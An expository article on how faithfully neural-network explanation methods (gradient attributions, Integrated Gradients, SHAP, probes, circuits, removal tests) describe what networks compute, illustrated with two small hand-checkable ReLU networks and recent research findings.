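# How faithfully explanation methods describe what neural networks compute

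## What an explanation of a neural network claims

An explanation method produces an account of why a neural network gave the output it gave. The account can be a heat map over the words of a sentence, a simplified model, a diagram of internal parts, or a paragraph that a language model writes about its own answer. The field that studies these methods is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Most methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a network already trained without regard to explaining it.

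People often have to treat such accounts as evidence and act on them, although the accounts can be wrong. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may be looking for the spurious cue that caused an error. A lender in the United States that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision, even when a machine-learning model made it.

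### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the computation of a network with $L$ layers as

$$\mathbf{a}^{(0)} = \mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{a}^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{a}^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{a}^{(L)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $\mathbf{y}$ is the output, and each $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ is a list of numbers. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden states, also called its activations. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They are mostly weights, which multiply the numbers coming into a layer, and biases, which the layer adds to the result. Parameters stay fixed after training, while hidden states change with the input.

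A network that sorts inputs into classes outputs one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A language model works the same way, and its classes are the tokens (words or word fragments) that might come next. An explanation of one output usually concerns a single number, the output score, which may be the probability or the logit of the class the network chose. The choice matters because a probability close to 1 can hardly rise further, however much the logit does.

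The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes as each number it depends on changes while the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient of an error measure with respect to the parameters. Many explanation methods instead use the gradient of the output score with respect to the input, which only describes how the network responds to very small changes to that input.

Two networks small enough to check by hand contain most of these parts. Each takes inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are 0 or 1 and uses the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The "both" network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so its parameters are two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The "either" network computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Its hidden unit has two weights of −1 and a bias of 1, and its output layer subtracts the hidden value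 from 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | "both" network | "either" network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a network this small, the formula is a sufficient explanation. The formula of a network with billions of parameters is also available to anyone who has the parameters, but it helps almost nobody understand the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes the difficulty as knowing the low-level components completely while the network's behaviour stays opaque. Any explanation a person can understand must therefore leave out most of the network, and problems start with what it substitutes for the parts it omits.

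### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Earlier work had often conflated the two. "Reasoning process" is a loose term for what a network does, and some explanations, such as a heat map over words, don't describe a process at all. A more useful definition is that an explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes the aspect of the network it is meant to describe.

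An explanation can help users without describing how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a question-answering system that displays a heat map with each answer, highlighting random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the maps that highlight words more sensible, trust those answers more, and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system arrived at its answers. A convincing but false explanation is worse for a judge who reads it alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the grounds for the prediction carry legal weight.

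An experiment has since tested something close to the imaginary case. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for them, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 57% of them as correct, and participants who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 66%. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments and was asked to defend the answer, not to report how R1 had reached it. Most of the increase was for correct answers, whose acceptance rose from 61% to 75%. For wrong answers, acceptance rose from about 54% to 57%, as calculated from the other figures, which means little with 25 people per condition. So a defence written by another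 model can persuade people to accept an answer, but this study is weak evidence that it makes them accept wrong ones.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence of error. Three readers who saw doctored word highlights judged that gender had influenced none of a classifier's predictions, although the classifier relied on gender. With ordinary highlights, they suspected that gender had an influence in 66% of cases.

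Jacovi and Goldberg drew a strict rule from the distinction. Nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The same goes for comparing an explanation with the reasons a person would give, because a model may reach its answer on other grounds, and a faithful explanation would then have to look wrong. (The rule has an obvious exception in networks like the two above, where anyone can read off the correct account.)

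Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured whether explanations that agree with human reasons are also more faithful. They used three language models, two explanation methods and a dataset in which people had marked the words that justify the right answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. For each example, they took the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked highest. They measured how far those words overlapped with the human marks, and how often keeping them preserved the model's prediction better than keeping an equal number of random words. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model and both methods. With 351 to 493 examples in each comparison, the study could have missed a true correlation smaller than about 0.14, and it covers only one dataset. The faithfulness score also depends on how the test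 blanks out the remaining words, and noise in a measure tends to pull its correlations towards zero. Even so, the result doesn't support using agreement with human reasons as a stand-in for faithfulness.

There is less agreement on what to use instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes every existing test as a proxy with its own assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had also warned against expecting a yes-or-no answer, because an explanation simplifies the network and will always fail to match it on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

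### Five claims and what would refute them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because researchers are free to choose both what to explain and what kind of thing will explain it. Once they have made these choices, they are bound by them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that any claim about a network's insides must be one an experiment could disprove, and repeats an older complaint that heat maps often aid intuition without making a testable claim. Explanations of neural networks make at least five different claims, and different experiments count as evidence against each.

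An attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one output, while a rationale picks out some features without scoring them. Both claim that certain features mattered to the output. The natural test is to change those features and watch the output. If removing a supposedly decisive word doesn't affect the score, the claim is doubtful. The claim may also be ambiguous, because a prediction can depend on certain words without those words being enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that a test which deletes the chosen words and a test which keeps only those words can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Neither ranking is a mistake until someone specifies which sense of "mattered" is meant.

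A claim that some information is present inside the network usually rests on a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chat model that refuses some requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations on new prompts no better than chance does not support the claim. If the probe succeeds, it shows only that an observer can read refusal from that layer. An earlier layer may have computed something else that shapes both the activations and the refusal, in which case the information the probe found plays no part in the decision.

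Other explanations offer a surrogate, a simpler model that behaves like the network and that people read in its place, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. A single mismatch refutes a claim of perfect agreement, and a claim of 95% agreement is refuted if fresh inputs from the same set give 80%. These claims cannot be checked unless the set is stated, because two models can agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on unusual ones.

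A claim that certain parts of a network produce a behaviour is a claim about a circuit, the set of internal components and connections said to carry out that behaviour. Testing it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's input or internal values. Researchers may ablate the circuit, removing it or its contribution, to see whether the behaviour survives. They may also keep only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears. Survival in the first test or disappearance in the second counts against the circuit as a full account, though a behaviour can survive ablation because other parts take over. Joshi and colleagues accept that a successful intervention on refusal supports the claim that changing a particular place in the network changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this place is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold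 for a new kind of prompt.

A language model makes the last claim, "this was my reason", when asked to explain its own answer. The claim is false if changing the stated reason doesn't change the answer but changing something the explanation omits does. A fluent explanation isn't evidence that the claim is true, because training on human explanations can teach a model to produce convincing ones regardless of what led to its answer.

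Much of the confusion in the field arises when researchers have evidence for one claim but state another. Joshi and colleagues find papers that report a correlation between a property and some activations, then describe those activations as controlling the network's behaviour.

### Behaviour and computation

An explanation can describe what a network does (behavioural) or how it does it (mechanistic). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on network internals, defines the behavioural approach as studying input–output pairs on a finite test set while treating the model as a black box. The mechanistic approach examines the activations and parameters that produce the outputs. A lookup table with the four rows printed above would be a perfect behavioural explanation of the "both" network, but it would leave out the addition and ReLU that the network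 uses.

Two networks can behave identically but compute very differently. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a one-way chain that gives the same outputs with the same probabilities at the moment of response. In the recurrent network the signal passes through every other unit, while in the chain it follows a single path. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that moment cannot tell the two apart, however many trials they run, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

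The same researchers compared training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed. On one task, a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) was enough to carry the answer in one run, while the smallest sufficient set they found in another run had five heads. Accuracy was 99% in the first run and 97% in the second. These results matter for testing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg had found that many existing tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but the recurrent network and the chain violate this assumption.

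Some papers, including *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, reserve the word "faithful" for explanations whose internal steps match the model's own. By that definition, matching the model's outputs is not enough to make a surrogate faithful. It seems more useful to call a surrogate faithful as an account of behaviour and to object when someone presents it as an account of computation.

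Explanations also differ in scope. A rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, while an examiner looking for discrimination wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. An ablation's average effect on the refusal rate over a set of prompts does not establish its effect on any one prompt, and a change that would have reversed one answer may have no effect on others. Mechanistic work is often narrower than it sounds. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one token, and that behaviour spread over a long passage of text remains hard to trace.

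### How often anyone checks

For their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The model recorded what each paper claimed without judging whether its test was any good. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the model 88% of the time. The percentages are rough, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too large for the imprecision to matter.

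The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Fifteen (44.1%) said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Ease of implementation guided the choice of method for 52.9%, and rigorous research backing for 29.4%. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measures plausibility. More than three quarters said that the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, but users can also find an unfaithful explanation helpful, such as the heat map of random words.

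## Attributing an output to its inputs

An attribution assigns a score to each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a loan application. Some methods calculate the scores from how the network's output responds to tiny changes in the input. Others measure each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs that represents the absence of the features. Below, $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the output score for an input $\mathbf{x}$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, $\mathbf{x}'$ is the baseline, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$.

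### Computing the scores

The simplest attribution scores each feature by its gradient, $\phi_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, evaluated at the input. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, computes all the scores. Gradients mislead when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, gives the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant.

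Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. It starts at the baseline and moves every feature towards its actual value at a steady rate, so that after a fraction $\alpha$ of the journey the network receives $\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')$. A feature's score is its average gradient along this straight path, multiplied by the distance the feature travelled:

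$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. In the levelled-off example, with a baseline of 0, the feature's attribution is the full 0.993.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Here the players are features. The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Starting with none, features arrive one at a time in some order, and each earns the change in output that its arrival causes. The Shapley value is a feature's average earnings over all possible orders:

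$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before feature $i$. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the formula to predictive models. Its usual version gives absent features the values they have in training examples and averages the resulting outputs. An exact calculation needs the value of every set of features, more than a million sets for 20 features, so most software works from a sample.

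Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. The method divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its value, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Variants differ in how they treat small or negative contributions. In a ReLU network without biases, a common variant reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input.

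### Why completeness and linearity are attractive

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}').$$

When the baseline is a set of inputs, the average output over the set replaces $f(\mathbf{x}')$. Shapley values are complete because, whatever order the features are added in, the separate changes in output add up to the total change. Integrated Gradients is similarly complete if the function is smooth enough along the path, because the changes due to each feature add up to the total change from one end of the path to the other.

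Linearity requires that if a model's features don't interact, so that $f(\mathbf{x}) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Many papers use a stronger version, in which the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

Completeness puts the scores in the units of the output and makes them account for all of its change from the baseline. It also rules out the gradient's mistake above, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the entire change. Linearity stops one feature's score from depending on another feature that has no bearing on it. Shapley showed that, for a given value function, only one rule has both properties while also giving equal credit to interchangeable features and no credit to a feature that never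 changes the value.

### Equal scores for different networks

The "both" and "either" networks show what such scores can leave out. Each network outputs 1 at the input (1,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). Removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value, 0.

| At input (1,1) | "both" network | "either" network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
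| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Output with one feature removed | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$. In the "both" network, the gradient is (0,0) for the first half of the path and (1,1) for the second. In the "either" network the order is reversed, so the average is the same. With Shapley values, the feature added second gets all the credit in the "both" network, and the feature added first gets it in the "either" network. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so the averages for the two networks are again the same.

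The two features are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so any complete method that treats them alike must give each a score of 0.5. Yet a person who wants to know whether the output depends on $x_1$ needs opposite answers for the two networks. The gradient differs between the networks here, but it can also mislead. Its scores of (0,0) for the "either" network suggest that neither feature matters, even though removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

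### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends far beyond small examples. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user wants to know how the output changes as feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and has two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with an applicant's income or that it falls. A rule $h$ maps the attribution $\Phi(f)$ to the probability that the user rejects the first hypothesis.

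Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models that behave as the first hypothesis describes and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that behave as the second describes. The rule's specificity is its worst performance on $\mathcal{F}_0$, and its sensitivity is its worst performance on $\mathcal{F}_1$:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

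A perfect rule scores 1 on both specificity (Spec) and sensitivity (Sens). Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1. By the theorem, $\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \leq 1$ for every complete and linear method and every rule for reading it, so no rule can guarantee a higher total than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either hypothesis inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models are too simple, and the common methods recover the right answer for them.

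An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Completeness makes the score $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the function's values in between. The model $f(x) = x$ gets a score of 1 and rises throughout the neighbourhood. A second model rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls with a slope of −1. Its output at $x = 1$ is also 1, so it gets the same score even though it falls throughout the neighbourhood. Changing a function outside the neighbourhood can therefore give it any score without affecting its local behaviour. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because the other features can contribute nothing.

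This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out an average case. They used one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of the models. Their calculation assumes a baseline with an average of zero and fails for some other baselines, but their formal statement omits this condition.

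They warn in particular against treating a score of zero as proof that a feature has no effect. Their example is a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to the measured benefit. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either kept or dropped. The warning is still sound. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has a Shapley value of zero, because adding a feature first raises the output by 1, adding it second lowers the output by 1, and the Shapley value averages the two. Yet removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1.

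### Experiments and direct queries

To test whether the theorem's conclusion applies to trained networks, the same team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varying the random seed. Five datasets were tables: wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the ages of abalone. The other three were the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Average test accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% on the seven classification tasks, and the abalone networks had a mean squared error of 4.5.

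For 20 test examples per dataset, the researchers moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the output. This gave them the true answers to two questions. The first was whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, which matters to a rejected applicant looking for a way to succeed. The second was whether the output varied unusually widely (above the 80th percentile of a comparison sample), which matters to a developer checking for spurious features. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 cut-offs.

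SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, three methods that examine the model's behavior only near the input did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input). On images, every method was near chance, but the team sampled ten single pixels per test, which is a hard case for any method. They published the image results only as curves, so there is no exact figure for how close to chance the methods came.

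Part of the failure may come from the experiment's rule for interpreting the scores. To test whether raising a feature would raise the output, the rule was to predict an increase whenever the score exceeded the cut-off. This rule fails even for the model $f(x) = 2x$. With a baseline of 0, the input −1 gets a score of −2, although raising $x$ raises the output. The sign problem disappears if the baseline is the feature's minimum value, and Integrated Gradients tended to do better with that baseline than with zeros. Applied papers interpret scores this way, so the experiment is a fair test of common practice, but it is weaker evidence about what a careful reader could learn from the scores. The theorem, however, covers every way of interpreting them.

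Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the network directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, a user can try random values in the range of interest and see whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate, the number of trials needed has a limit. For example, suppose a network's output changes no faster than its input, and a user wants to detect a 1% change in output when features move by up to 5%. By their formula, five trials on a single feature give a 92% chance of detection and no false alarms. For ten features moving together, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries are therefore practical for one word or one entry on a form, but can be impractical for an arbitrary patch of pixels without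 further assumptions.

### Correlated features and retraining

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved another impossibility result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher importance score in that model, typically an average of absolute SHAP values over a dataset. It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training procedure can produce. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides every pair without ties, not that scores add up.

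The main assumption is that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. The ranking is therefore wrong for any model that relies more on the lower-ranked feature. If the features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither, each order occurs half the time.

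All of the conflict comes from retraining. For one fixed model, sorting the features by score gives a faithful and complete ranking, ties aside, and Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. (They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. It proves no such thing, since SHAP has both properties.)

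Their example is a lender whose model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model is trained with one random seed, the lender may cite low income as the main reason for a refusal, and with another seed, high debt. They call the notice a coin flip. But the two seeds produce two models, which may rely on different features, and an applicant is owed the reason that applies to the model used in their case. The instability matters more to an auditor drawing conclusions about the lender's method in general. For that purpose, they propose averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which cut reversals to below 1%, though the average may not describe any model the lender has used.

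How often the problem arises in practice depends on the kind of model. Using gradient-boosted decision trees, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For neural networks, their argument assumes that training makes one feature in each group dominant. It is also unclear how much the true effects of two features must differ for their ranking to be stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, Caraker and colleagues report reversals in 48% of cases in one table and none in another.

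### What the baseline and value function decide

Defenders of attribution can reply that the scores correctly measure what they were designed to measure. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method defines importance through choices, such as the baseline, the path and the value function, and that the scores have no meaning apart from those choices. In their view, dependence on the baseline is a fault only if a researcher conceals the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one.

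They illustrate this with the function $x_1 x_2$, which has the same four outputs as the "both" network. Changing the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) changes the scores at (1,1) from (0.5, 0.5) to (0,1), because only $x_2$ now differs from the baseline. The new baseline also separates the two small networks, since the "either" network gets scores of (0,0). A path from (0,0) that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ also separates them, giving (0,1) for the "both" network and (1,0) for the "either" network.

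The reply answers the objection that SHAP or Integrated Gradients calculates its scores incorrectly. It does not help a reader who wants to know how the output would respond to a change, because the theorem holds even when the reader knows the method and the baseline. The two networks would still have identical scores if the (0,0) baseline and the straight path were fully reported. The baseline that does separate them just gives $f(1,1) - f(1,0)$, which the reader could get by querying the network directly at those two inputs.

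For images, a common baseline is a black picture. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero even if its blackness determined the output. An average image avoids that problem, but the average ImageNet photo is a uniform grey, which is no more natural an input. Other researchers use a blurred copy of the picture, or average the scores over many training examples used as baselines. The path from the baseline to the input may cross images unlike any the network saw in training, where its gradients can be erratic.

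When features are correlated, Shapley scores also depend on how the method fills in absent features. Suppose a network computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The average output is 0.5, so at (1,1) there is 0.5 of credit to divide. One value function fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, and gives scores of 0.5 and 0. Another averages over the data that match the present features. Knowing $x_2$ then reveals $x_1$, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.25, and $x_2$ gets credit even though the network never uses it. The first scores describe the network itself better, though they depend on its behaviour on inputs such as (1,0), which never occur in the data. The second describe how informative each feature is about the output.

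Sarpong and Commey turn these choices into a ten-item checklist for published attributions. It covers the baseline, path and value function, as well as which output number the scores explain, what counts as a feature, how many samples the calculation used, and which known failures might apply. It also includes evidence that the scores depend on the trained weights. This matters because guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, produces nearly the same picture after researchers randomise the weights, which no choice of baseline can justify.

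### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different scores for the same output. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows nine widely varying heat maps for one photograph of a bird. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and, according to Sarpong and Commey, found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

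Deng and colleagues infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful because they assume that only one attribution can be faithful. The small networks are evidence against that assumption. At (1,1), the gradient gives the "both" network scores of 1 and 1 while Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5, and each is correct about a different comparison. Agreement between methods is not a reliable sign of faithfulness either. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on both networks, but neither shows how the networks differ.

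When explanation methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that the methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features. The second check is to compare their baselines and value functions, and the third is to rerun each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the disagreement is approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks counts as a finding about the network. Many published comparisons, such as those between plain gradients and SHAP, would fail the second check.

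Past performance on other networks is a poor basis for choosing a method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image models and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers, the other main design. When maps were scored by their agreement with a box drawn around the object, methods that build the map from a late layer scored highest on convolutional networks and most transformers. Scoring against finer outlines showed that much of this lead arose because boxes are too coarse to distinguish good maps from mediocre ones. Both tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper's measure of faithfulness, which tracks how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden, barely separated the methods.

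## Testing an attribution by changing the input

A removal test checks an explanation against the network's behaviour. The tester deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest, or replaces them with something that represents their absence, and runs the network again. If the explanation is right about which features mattered, the output score should change as it predicts.

### Three measures

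Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, apply to a rationale $R$. Let $\mathbf{x}_R$ be the input that keeps only the rationale and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R}$ the input that lacks it. Then

$$\mathrm{Suff}(R) = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_R), \qquad \mathrm{Comp}(R) = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R}).$$

To test an attribution, researchers usually treat its top few features as the rationale. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the rationale is kept, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good.

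On the two small networks, with 0 again standing for absence, the rationale $\{x_1\}$ at the input (1,1) gets these results:

| | "both" network | "either" network |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only $x_1$, at (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| Output without $x_1$, at (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 1 | 0 |

In the "both" network $x_1$ is needed but not enough, and in the "either" network the reverse is true. The removal test detects this difference, whereas Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave the two networks identical scores. The test does not detect it for the rationale $\{x_1, x_2\}$, which gets a perfect 0 and 1 on both networks.

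Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the attribution scores themselves. A perturbation $\mathbf{I}$ is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The attribution predicts that the output will fall by $\boldsymbol{\phi}^\top\mathbf{I}$, each score times the amount subtracted, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{Infid}(\boldsymbol{\phi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{I}}\Big[\big(\boldsymbol{\phi}^\top \mathbf{I} - [f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{I})]\big)^2\Big].$$

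Infidelity depends heavily on the perturbations used. Removing one feature from the "both" network at (1,1) lowers the output by 1. The gradient's scores of (1,1) predict this exactly, while Integrated Gradients' scores of (0.5, 0.5) give an infidelity of 0.25. Removing both features together also lowers the output by 1, but here Integrated Gradients is exact and the gradient predicts a fall of 2, giving an infidelity of 1. In practice the perturbations can be tiny. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses 50 draws of random noise per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. Most networks are close to linear over such a short distance, so the plain gradient should do well on this test almost by definition, even where the output has levelled off and the gradient misses most of a feature's effect.

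Sarpong and Commey list completeness itself as a further measure, but complete methods pass it automatically, however badly they divide the total.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Choosing how many features to remove is awkward, so many researchers remove them gradually. In the deletion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko paired with an insertion test in 2018, the tester removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first and plots the model's output score as more pixels are removed. If the attribution is good, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which uses 100 steps and replaces missing pixels with the average colour of the training images.

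*EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that attributions which did well on the deletion curve did badly on the insertion curve, and vice versa. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that the two tests ranked attributions differently on networks that outline objects in images, with insertion tending to favour broader maps. We would expect this from the small networks, since deletion rewards features the network needs and insertion rewards features that are enough.

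*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. An attribution built this way will score well whatever else is wrong with it, so its score is no longer independent evidence that it is faithful.

### Damage from removal

The main fault of removal tests is that they damage the input. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, so training does little to determine how a network responds to it. If the score falls, the deleted features may have mattered, or the network may have reacted to the damage. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white ones. Blacking out part of a black cat leaves that part black, so the network's confidence may even rise although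 the deleted pixels were decisive.

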